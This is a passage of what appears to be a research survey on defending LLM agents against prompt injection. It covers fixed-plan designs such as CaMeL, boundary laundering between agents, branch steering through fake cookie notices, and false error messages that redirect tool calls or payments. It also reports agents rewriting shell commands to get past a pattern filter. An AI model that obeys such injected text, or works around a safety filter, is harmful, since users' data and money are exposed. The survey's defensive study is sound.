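| Exception | Failed or unexpected step | Well: an outsider can often cause either one |
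| Search for a handler, based on the stack | Replanner, which reads the failure report and earlier results | Partly: the search selects existing code, while the replanner writes new steps |
| Shadow stack | Protected record of completed steps | Partly: the record can prove which steps ran, but not that their results are true |

The most useful similarity is between the unwinder and the replanner. Both are trusted components that determine what happens next from data an attacker may have altered, and both act when the normal protection has lapsed. In the PowerDNS attack, a single hostile reply corrupted the data and caused the error. A hostile tool result can do the same to an agent if it makes a step fail and supplies the text that the replanner reads about the failure.

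Microsoft loosened its checks for compatibility, so that legitimate programs could recover from errors. Agent designers have the same reason to let agents replan after failures.

The comparison is weaker for what happens after the error. A program's handlers exist before anything goes wrong, so even a successful CHOP attack starts with code that a programmer wrote for some other error. A replanner writes new steps after the failure. If hostile text influences those steps, the attack is closer to code injection, where the attacker supplies the instructions, than to code reuse. The new plan can still only call tools that the agent has, but the attacker may influence which tools it calls, in what order and with what arguments. A tool that runs shell commands removes most of that limit.

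W⊕X, the ban on executing writable memory, largely stopped code injection in programs. The equivalent rule for an agent would forbid any step that depends on outside data, including the repair in the billing example.

Duta and colleagues' remedy does not transfer well to agents either. A program produces every return address itself, so it can keep a second copy and compare the two. Undamaged return addresses lead the unwinder to the right handler. An agent has no earlier, correct copy of an error message to compare with the one it receives. It can keep a protected record that it called the billing service and received a particular reply, but this does not establish that the reply is true, because a malicious helper agent can invent a failure without altering the record.

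Replanning also has no exact list of valid targets. A compiler can list every handler in a program because each one has an address, but nobody can list every reasonable repair to a plan before the failure occurs, and whether a step is acceptable often depends on its meaning. Sending a sales chart to the user's manager and sending it to a stranger use the same tool with different arguments. A list of permitted tools would treat them alike, much as coarse-grained CFI allows too many jumps.

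Stopping also solves less for an agent than for a program. Litchfield could recommend ending a corrupted program immediately, and the operating system would reclaim its memory. An agent that stops halfway may already have sent an email or made a payment, and cleanup code cannot reliably undo either.

### Chained tool calls and return-oriented programming

In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) liken return-oriented programming, a software exploit technique, to attacks in which an agent combines tools that are harmless individually. For example, an agent could leak a secret by using one tool to read a private file and another to send it over the network.

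*STAC* (2025) had already studied such chains. Its software generates sequences of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last looks harmless, then writes ordinary-looking requests that lead an agent through them. The user is the attacker in these tests, so planning before reading outside data would not help.

Shah and Kathrotia tested three generations of Google's Gemini Flash models on 354 attack tasks. The oldest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, carried out 72.9% of the attacks, and the newest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, carried out 84.5%. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the rise to better planning and error recovery. Five scanners that inspect one tool at a time flagged none of the 32 tools involved. The tools were harmless in themselves, and the benchmark's legitimate tasks used the same ones, so inspecting tools separately cannot detect this kind of attack. A defense that tracked data between tools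 and restricted each tool through the operating system blocked every attack that reached a forbidden action.

The analogy fits in that the harm comes from the sequence, so a new plan can be dangerous even if every tool in it is approved. But a tool is a complete function that someone meant the agent to use, and in that respect the older attacks that called whole library functions are a better match. The experiments also provide little evidence about plan-then-execute agents specifically, because the agents chose their calls over many turns and many of the attacks arrived as routine work orders. Only one group of 30 tasks focused on indirect prompt injection, and Gemini 3.5 Flash carried out 19 of those attacks.

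Shah and Kathrotia tried a simple defense that searched the agent's commands for forbidden patterns and returned an error when it found one. In attacks that relied on shell commands, the model responded to the error by rewriting the command in a form that the filter missed. The attacks succeeded in 19 of 30 tasks with the filter and 17 of the same 30 without it. The difference is too small to show that the filter made things worse, but the filter clearly gave no protection, because the agent treated the error as another failure to work around.

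## Fixed plans: what they guarantee and which tasks they fail

In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which applies planning before reading very strictly. Its plan is a program that tool results cannot rewrite. CaMeL also checks data, which control-flow integrity alone does not do. Other groups have since extended CaMeL, rerun it and looked for weaknesses in it.

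### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables, which the planner does not see.
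3. When a step has to make sense of outside text, the interpreter hands the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value of the kind the program asked for, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that looks at the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

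Nikolaou and colleagues give a three-step plan for telling Bob about a meeting. The program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. Hostile text posted in the channel reaches only the quarantined model, after the planner has finished, so it can change the address but can't add a step.

The policy then determines whether the message is sent. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would block the misdirected message, but it would also block the legitimate one, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted source.

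The planner also has to write code for results it has not seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks did not specify the format of the results. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at a result, but CaMeL's planner needs it in advance, so the researchers added it to every description. In the billing example, a new reply format would break the program even if the address had stayed the same.

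### The guarantee and its assumptions

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the guarantee in two parts. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a control-flow plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The agent is "CaMeL-secure" under a set of policies 𝒮 if it has control-flow integrity and also enforces 𝒮 on every tool call, so the two properties are the same when there are no policies.

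The condition "given the values the tools return" allows branch steering, in which false data determines which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, using the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, chat, banking and travel software and in which attackers plant text in tool results. The results give an idea of how much the plan achieves without policies. Pairing each banking task with each attack gives 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would normally never contain, so planning first is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan may already contain everything the attacker needs, so protection depends on the policies.

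CaMeL makes the usual assumption that the user's request is trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) argues that this is too optimistic for companies, where phishing can get an attacker's text into the request itself. It suggests screening requests before the planner reads them.

The plan must also not let the data determine which actions the agent takes. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some of Garby and colleagues' runs, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. Control-flow integrity held because every step was in the plan, but it protected nothing, much as with the file-sharing client smbclient. Attacks of this kind succeeded in two runs with CaMeL's policies switched off, and in none with them on.

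The policies depend on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged while the variable keeps its public label. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could also make CaMeL treat the value as trusted. These look like repairable faults in the interpreter, but CaMeL has no proof that rules out others. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs.

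### Errors inside the interpreter

The plan is a Python program, so exceptions can occur here too. Tallam and Miller object that even CaMeL's restricted Python keeps "exception-driven control flow". This makes it harder to tell from the program's text which steps can follow which and where information can go.

They also describe how exceptions can leak secrets. If a step throws an exception only when a secret meets some condition, anyone who can tell whether the error occurred learns one bit about the secret on each run. They propose having each step return a result marked "ok" or "error", so that the same code handles both outcomes, and replacing Python with a small language that has no exceptions. They report no tests of either proposal.

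Garby and colleagues found a related problem in how CaMeL retries after a failed run. The interpreter runs inside a loop where error messages from one attempt influence the next. This loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so each new attempt starts without the earlier labels, even if the error depended on outside data. Someone who can repeat the attempts freely could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

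CaMeL censors the error messages to limit the damage, but offers no formal guarantee that this works. Censoring also limits what the planner can repair, because it learns less about each error. Xiang and colleagues describe CaMeL's plan as fixed throughout execution, but the system does replan in a limited way, and its guarantee is weaker when it does.

### Outside data in another agent's instructions

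Peters-Gill and colleagues studied what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. In their systems, a parent agent calls child agents as tools, and each child treats the parent as its user, so the child's planner trusts whatever the parent writes.

The system had three agents, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The orchestrator got the data from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarize it, and passed the summary to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

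The attack did not change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator's program had inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the planted instruction as part of its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The system as a whole lacked control-flow integrity even though each of the three agents had it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

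They also prove that the problem is general. Suppose users can ask any agent to call any of its tools and pass the result on. Then no system with two or more agents and at least one untrusted tool has control-flow integrity. The agent with that tool must have either a child or a parent:

- If it has a child, it can put the tool's result into the child's instructions.
- If it has a parent, the parent can receive the result and put it into the next instruction to the same agent.

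The parent's case closely resembles replanning because an agent's output comes back to it as part of its instructions. A replanner that reads a tool's error message is in much the same position as the notification agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives the parent one channel for the instruction, which the child's planner reads, and another for data, which the child's program can use but its planner cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

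To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. They configured no policies, so the results reflect control-flow integrity alone. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent runs CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
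| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The average success rate was only 0.2%, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that low rates may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger attacks adapted to the system could do better. Their job-applicant example shows that a planted instruction can get through even on a model as recent as GPT-5.2.

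### What CaMeL costs on existing benchmarks

A fixed plan also stops the agent from completing some useful tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. Better planners apparently foresee more, so the loss from fixed plans should shrink over time.

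Most of the failures happened because the planner fixed its plan before seeing any data. In some runs, a helper agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby one instead. The orchestrator's program continued with the wrong data because the plan did not account for the substitution.

The policies also block some harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and without attacks. CaMeL completed 49. The policies blocked at least 17, and in 22 others the plan did not do what the user wanted. Garby and colleagues saw a similar effect on the banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 of 48 with them on.

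Xiang and colleagues explain why a fixed policy can be too strict and too lenient at once. CaMeL's rule for sending money in AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the account details come from the invoice. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop, the agent may look up the price online. A hostile page can inflate the amount, and the rule allows the payment because it restricts only the recipient.

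*CaMeLoT* avoids some wasted work by checking the whole plan against the rules before the agent calls any tool. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the violation and writes a new plan. This replanning is not exposed to outside data because the agent has not read any yet. But it can repair only faults that are visible in the plan, so it would not have helped with the billing service's missing address.

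### Tasks that need the plan to change

AgentDojo is a weak test for that kind of failure. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, the planner can foresee that the agent must read the file and then send the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A defense that never replans can therefore fail all six and lose only about 6% of the tasks.

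AgentDyn, the benchmark that Li and colleagues released in February 2026, has 60 handwritten tasks that all require such changes. They cover shopping, GitHub (a site for sharing code) and daily life, and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. To finish a task, the agent must also follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds in outside data:

- A bank holds a payment of more than $500 until the agent enters a one-time password from the user's inbox.
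- GitHub rejects an upload because of a conflict and explains how to resolve it.
- A download fails because the destination folder does not exist.

The replies from the bank and GitHub report failures and include instructions for the agent's next step, as an injection would. A defense that makes the agent ignore every outside instruction protects it from injections but also prevents it from finishing the task.

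Combining the user tasks with nine or ten attacker goals in each area gives 560 attack cases. These are the results for GPT-4o without a defense and with four defenses that restrict what the agent may do:

| Defense | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| Tool Filter | 8.33% | 4.91% | 4.22% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
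| Progent | 6.67% | 5.83% | 1.69% |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% |

Before the agent starts, Tool Filter removes the tools that seem irrelevant to the request, and Li and colleagues found that it usually removed some that the agent needed later. Progent, which updates the agent's permissions during the task, gradually blocked almost every useful tool on long tasks. DRIFT, which uses a second model to judge departures from an initial plan, kept the most utility of the four but still lost almost half.

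CaMeL completed no tasks on any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried, and no attacks succeeded. An agent that did nothing would get the same scores. The 0% attack success rate is not evidence that CaMeL resisted any attack, because a run that breaks down early may never reach the hostile text or the tool the attacker wants to misuse. AgentDojo provides better evidence of its security, because CaMeL finishes many tasks there.

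Low utility also makes the other defenses look better than they are. Dividing the attack success rate by the utility under attack gives the number of successful attacks per 100 completed tasks. That number is about 68 with no defense, 86 with Tool Filter, 29 with Progent and 3 with DRIFT. It is undefined for CaMeL because both rates are zero. By this rough measure, Tool Filter did worse than no defense, even though its attack success rate was a ninth of the undefended rate.

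### How far to trust the AgentDyn figures

Li and colleagues concentrated on older models, such as GPT-4o from 2024, because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack in training. With no defense, that attack succeeded in 37.8% of cases against GPT-4o but only 5.0% against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Defenses could therefore prevent few attacks on the newer models, but they could still greatly reduce utility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72% of the tasks without a defense and 28% with DRIFT.

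The ranking of the defenses also depends on the model. DRIFT completed far more tasks than Progent with GPT-4o, but with GPT-5.1 it completed only 1.67% of them, compared with 15% for Progent.

The main tests used a single attack, a fixed template from AgentDojo that presents the planted instruction as important. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing with a fixed attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. Its software rewrites an injection over several rounds, using only whether each version worked as feedback. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%, and against PIGuard, a filter for hostile text, from 0% to 28%. The low figure for DRIFT on AgentDyn may therefore be too favorable.

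Rewording an attack should not help against CaMeL if its policies are correct, because CaMeL checks where a value came from, not how the text is worded. In the AutoDojo tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, and it reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

Three of AgentDyn's authors, Hao Li, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, also wrote DRIFT, which did best of the four defenses in the GPT-4o results. They report DRIFT's losses openly, and nothing suggests that they favored it, but a rerun by an outside group would carry more weight. Xiao also co-wrote Xiang and colleagues' paper, which repeats the count of 6 dynamic tasks in 97, citing AgentDyn, so it does not independently confirm the count.

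Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's complete failure to its static program, which is plausible because every task needs a change of plan. The setup may also have contributed, since Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs policies written for each set of tasks.

They also classified the 60 tasks by how much the user leaves to outside data. In 12 tasks the user leaves the action open, and in 30 the user names the action but not all its details. In the remaining 18, the user specifies everything, so anything unexpected presumably comes from the environment, such as a demand for a one-time password. A planner that knew about such demands could prepare for some of them.

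## Recovery branches written into the plan in advance

An agent can recover from a foreseen failure without replanning if its plan already contains a branch for that failure, such as "if the folder does not exist, create it and try again".

Computer-use agents are a hard test of this idea because they work from screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard, so nearly every action depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents, with a planner that writes the whole program without ever seeing the screen. They argue that this can work because the likely situations at each step are predictable, even though the number of possible screens is practically unlimited. For instance, a browser may or may not be open, and a website may or may not show a cookie notice.

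### Observe, verify, act

The planner's instructions tell it to build the program from a repeated cycle:

1. **Observe.** A quarantined model describes the screenshot, or the program collects the text and buttons on the page.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible". It answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch.
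3. **Act.** A quarantined model finds the coordinates of the button or field that the plan describes, and the interpreter clicks or types there. The program then checks whether the screen changed. If it did not, the program can try another description of the button or move to a fallback.

In one test task, the agent starts on a drugs.com page and is told to "browse the natural products database". GPT-5 wrote a plan that first checks whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty search page. The agent then looks for the site's own search box if it is on a website, or opens a browser if it is on the desktop. Gemini 3 Pro's plan for the same task had fewer branches and tended to send the agent off the site to search for other databases.

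### The size of the plans

Foerster and colleagues compared these plans with the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo and with plans for screen tasks written from a general prompt that did not explain the cycle. The table shows averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, general prompt | Screen tasks, with the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
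| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Plans for screen tasks had roughly three times as many branches as plans for AgentDojo, and teaching the planner to expect problems more than tripled the number again. About half the steps in the largest plans are fallbacks that a given run never reaches.

All this preparation creates a security risk. On average, 24.2 of the 39.7 branches depend on an answer from a quarantined model that reads whatever the page displays. A false answer at any of those branches could change what the agent does next.

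### How much utility remains

The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in browsers, office programs and other desktop software. A script can properly check 339 of them. In the main results, fixed plans retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improved smaller open models by up to 19%. In both comparisons, the fixed plans had more attempts than the undefended agents.

| Model reading the screen | Tasks | No defense, one attempt | Fixed plan, one attempt | Fixed plan, several attempts |
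|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The 109 it had solved undefended | 109 (100%) | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) in five attempts |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) in three attempts |

The 57% figure counts a task as solved if any of five independently written plans worked, and it falls to 28.4% with a single attempt. Likewise, the small model's improvement becomes a slight loss when both agents get one attempt. Repeated attempts are a reasonable way to measure what a planner can do, but they assume that someone can recognize the successful one. They are also less suitable for tasks such as sending an email, where a user may not be able to undo four failed attempts.

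The comparison with Claude understates the relative performance of fixed plans because it uses only the 109 tasks that the undefended agent happened to solve, and that agent would probably fail some of them on a second run. But Claude had only 15 steps per task. It scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark under that limit, against a published 58.1% with 50 steps, so the test provides little evidence about longer tasks.

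*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping group, makes a fairer comparison. It gave both kinds of agent the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks. The reactive agent completed 51.0% of the tasks, and the agent with prepared branches completed 38.8%. The loss was largest in spreadsheets, where completed tasks fell from 35 to 14 out of 47. In the code editor VS Code, the agent with prepared branches did better, completing 18 of 23 tasks while the reactive agent completed 14. The agent with prepared branches also restricted what each branch could do, so planning in advance may not account for the whole difference.

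The observe-verify-act prompt clearly helped. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved undefended, plans written under the general prompt succeeded on 11 within three attempts (18.3%), and plans with the cycle succeeded on 35 (58.3%). However, the new prompt also included advice on cookie notices and navigating websites, so the 40-percentage-point gain can't be attributed entirely to the cycle.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of model reading the screen. On a set of 17 tasks, the agent completed 12 with GPT-5 as the planner and 4 with the weakest planners. Replacing UI-TARS with Claude as the model reading the screen raised the rate of success within five attempts on the 60 tasks only from 65.0% to 68.3%.

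Prepared branches also keep token use fairly low. Foerster and colleagues found that an agent with prepared branches used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. They also adapted Fides, a related defense that hides the values of tool results but calls the planner again at every step. It completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because the planner processed the whole history at each call.

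### Branch steering

Fixing the plan does not prevent branch steering, the use of false data to choose the agent's path through its plan. Foerster and colleagues, who named the attack, tested two versions, both placed in advertisements on web pages:

- **A fake cookie notice.** The plan included a routine for dismissing cookie notices. The agent clicked the fake one and ended up on a website that the attacker controlled.
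- **An altered image.** The quarantined model chose the link to a particular drug instead of the database the user wanted, and gave a plausible reason for its choice.

They also tried two checks that stop the agent when something looks wrong. One compares the quarantined model's answer with the page's underlying structure. The other adds an independent model that also examines the screenshot.

Both attacks could get past the checks. The structural check flagged the fake notice in 6 of 10 runs, and the check with an independent model flagged a more capable version in 5 of 10. The structural check also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the independent model on 3, mostly by flagging real cookie notices. The altered image passed even when the researchers set the strongest check to accept many false alarms, but they showed this only on one page and one small open model. That check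 also raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

In both attacks, the agent only looked for something on the page and clicked it, as its plan told it to, so checking its steps against the plan would reveal nothing wrong. This resembles control-flow bending, where every jump is legal but the attacker influences which ones the program makes. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, compare such manipulation to a data-only attack, because a changed value can select a different path through a program without adding anything to it.

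Screen agents have a further weakness because the effect of a planned click depends on what is under the pointer. The click may open a tab or confirm a payment, whereas a planned call to an email tool always sends an email. Piet and colleagues point out that a misled model can therefore send a planned click to the wrong target without changing the program. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies for the same reason. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but it can't restrict what a click does from the coordinates alone, without knowing what is on the screen.

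Zingrillo and colleagues later tested branch steering more widely, on 101 tasks that included bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medication doses. The attacks that suited ordinary screen agents succeeded 94.4% of the time against a reactive agent and 89.5% of the time against the fixed-plan design from January, so fixing the plan gave almost no protection against them.

### What the fixed plan still prevents

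Zingrillo and colleagues ran the same January design on the prompt-injection cases in OS-Harm, an existing benchmark for computer-use agents, and it stopped all 51 attacks.

An attacker who can only steer also depends on what the user's task happens to involve. Foerster and colleagues set out what different goals would require:

| Attacker's goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Make the task fail, or send the agent to a hostile site | One false answer during a common routine |
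| Transfer money or submit a form | A plan that already includes such a step, at least two false answers that agree with each other, and an agent logged in to the service |
| Steal data | A plan that reads information and later sends it somewhere, with false answers at both points |
| Run an action that is absent from the plan | Impossible |

This ranking comes from reasoning about plans, since their own attacks only misdirected clicks. The last row holds for the calls in the program, but a misdirected click can have an effect the planner never intended.

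A person or a program can also inspect a finished plan before the agent acts. Few users will read 213 lines of code, but software can go through every branch and attach limits to it.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a defense called COBRA on this idea. Before the agent starts, the planner lists the sites, tools and values that each branch may use. Software outside the agent then compares every outgoing web request and tool call with the limits for the current branch. If a branch permits a payment of $40, the software blocks a request to pay $80, even if content on a web page caused the model to make it.

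COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in its own benchmark and kept 97% of the utility of the fixed-plan design without limits. The perfect score is less surprising because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only when the harmful action breaks the limits in force. COBRA also needs a trusted description of each website to distinguish between operations on it. Without such descriptions, it could restrict only which sites the agent contacted. In a separate test on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded without the descriptions, and COBRA blocked all 14 with them. It cannot check a price that appears only on the screen and never in a request.

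### Failures that nobody listed

Xiang and colleagues object that nobody can list every failure in advance. Their second example is a coding agent that has to run a set of tests and fix whatever fails. One failure may come from an off-by-one error in a boundary check, another from two processes that interfere with each other. Each repair can also change which test fails next. The useful steps therefore depend on a log that does not exist when the planner writes the plan.

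Piet and colleagues think such tasks are less common than they seem. They reviewed 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of shopping sites, forums and other web services, and judged that a planner could write a complete program in advance for every one. They did not run an agent, and they assumed that each site had a complete and trusted programming interface, but the forum's real interface supported only 33% of the forum tasks. By contrast, CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, all of which Li and colleagues designed to require a change of plan.

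Six of the same researchers then helped build such an agent, and their experience supports Xiang and colleagues. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, an agent that works from a hand-prepared catalog of website operations. Its planner writes a program and tests it against simulated failures, such as error codes, missing fields and empty results. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, averaged over three models, compared with 66.7% for a reactive agent with the same catalog. Planning first can therefore increase utility when the planner is given an exact description of each operation.

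The prepared branches still did not cover every failure. In one example, an agent has to add a piece of clothing to a wishlist. The site's documentation describes the quantity as optional, but the live site returns an error when the request omits it. A tested branch can detect the failed request and stop cleanly, but it can't correct for an undocumented requirement. Baya therefore gives the planner a restricted error report and lets it rewrite the program up to three times, so the 77.8% includes some replanning. Chow and colleagues conclude that web agents "must revise and repair failing plans".

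More branches help with ordinary failures. Zingrillo and colleagues had the planner write five plans for each task and merge them into one program with alternative routes. The merged plans completed 27 of 55 tasks on the first attempt, all of which had previously needed two to five attempts. Planning cost rose from $0.33 to $0.59 per task. But an attacker might steer the agent into any of the extra routes.

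In the billing example, the planner might write a branch for when the service reports that the address is gone. The agent would then open the service's documentation, have the quarantined model extract the new address, and request the invoices from there. The planner could also handle an unknown reply format by having the quarantined model pick out the dates and amounts. With those branches, the agent might draw the chart without replanning.

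An outsider who could forge the error would then control whether the agent consulted the documentation, and one who could edit the documentation would choose the address the agent used. Restricting all requests to the billing company's site would stop the agent from contacting a stranger's server, but the agent could still plot false figures. Neither outsider could make the agent email the sales data, because the plan has no step that sends email.

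The branch works only if the planner predicted the right kind of repair. If the new address also required a different login or an extra field, the program would have no branch for it. The agent would have to stop or pass details of the failure to the planner.

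## Failure messages that reach the planner as free text

When a planner reads a service's error message verbatim, whoever wrote the message influences the next plan. Researchers have proposed several reasons why agents so readily follow instructions in such messages, some better tested than others.

**After a failure, the agent looks for a remedy.** Its responses to honest errors are good evidence for this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), an engineering report, notes that an agent shown only a raw error often apologizes instead of trying again, and that specific advice led to many more recoveries than a generic request to retry. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute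 Arbitrary Malicious Code* that false errors exploit the same tendency, but they did not test this explanation separately.

**The message seems to come from the system.** Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGIL* that models treat tool reports as binding rules but emails only as information. The evidence is indirect. Woo and colleagues gave 13 open models the same feedback in different parts of the conversation, and its position alone could change what a model did next. But none of the feedback was malicious, so the experiment does not show that an attacker gains by imitating the system.

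An agent may obey a false error message because doing so seems to unblock the user's task, whereas obeying a stray instruction in an email means abandoning the task. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments below isolates it.

### False errors compared with other attacks

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested false errors alongside eleven other attacks and combinations of attacks. The attacker runs a tool server that the user has connected to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, the server returns a fake error that makes the result conditional on an extra, unrelated step, such as changing a stored phone number. The benchmark runs real tools and counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's change took place.

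The tests covered ten models and 65 user tasks. The agents chose each call after reading the previous results, so the rates are for models that weren't constrained by a fixed plan.

| Attack | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| False error in a tool's result | 39.2% | 1.3% (GPT-5) | 85.3% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Tool result posing as a new request from the user | 45.7% | 0.3% (GPT-5) | 91.8% (GPT-4o-mini) |
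| Instruction in a tool's description | 20.2% | 0.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 66.9% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Instruction in a retrieved document | 20.0% | 0.0% (five models) | 75.0% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Tool that redirects the agent to a malicious replacement | 53.8% | 8.8% (Qwen3 30B) | 93.8% (GPT-4o-mini) |

False errors succeeded about twice as often as instructions in documents, but that comparison is weak. Every success rate for the document attack is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that it was tested on only about 20 cases per model. The average success rate across all twelve attacks was 40.4%, so false errors were about as effective as the rest.

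The comparison with user impersonation is more informative because both attacks put the same kind of instruction in the same place and differ only in how they introduce it. Posing as an error evidently works well. It worked better than posing as the user on four models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and worse on six.

In the false-error tests, the agents also had no legitimate alternative to the malicious tool. When Zhang and colleagues added one and gave the malicious tool a similar name, the attack's success rate fell to 14.6%, partly because some agents picked the legitimate tool and never saw the error.

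The redirection attack is the closest to the billing example. The first tool returns a message saying that it has been withdrawn and naming a replacement. The attacker also controls the replacement, which requests information it does not need, such as the name of the agent's model. GPT-5 almost never obeyed a false error, but this attack succeeded against it in 75% of cases. The leaked information was fairly harmless, but the result is worrying for replanning because the billing agent has to follow a service to its new address.

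Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. GPT-5 is an exception in that it resisted false errors, and it still completed 84% of the users' tasks under attack.

### Errors that change only an argument

An attacker may not need to add a step if the plan already contains a payment. A false error message can give a different recipient or amount without changing the sequence of tools. A rule that compares the tools in the old and new plans would catch an added transfer but miss this change.

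Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in SIREN, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo to 496 tools, some of them malicious. In 150 cases of "error hijacking", a tool returns a made-up operating restriction and new values for a later call, such as the payment the user requested. In 272 cases of "runtime hijacking", a tool's result includes an instruction to take an additional action, often justified by a made-up emergency. The two categories overlap somewhat, because the benchmark's overview also gives an example of error hijacking that sends the agent to another tool.

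In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-max and the second for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A task counts as completed only if the agent also resisted the attack.

| Defense | Error hijacking: attack success | Error hijacking: tasks completed | Runtime hijacking: attack success | Runtime hijacking: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% / 48.7% | 13.3% / 8.7% | 75.4% / 56.6% | 12.1% / 12.9% |
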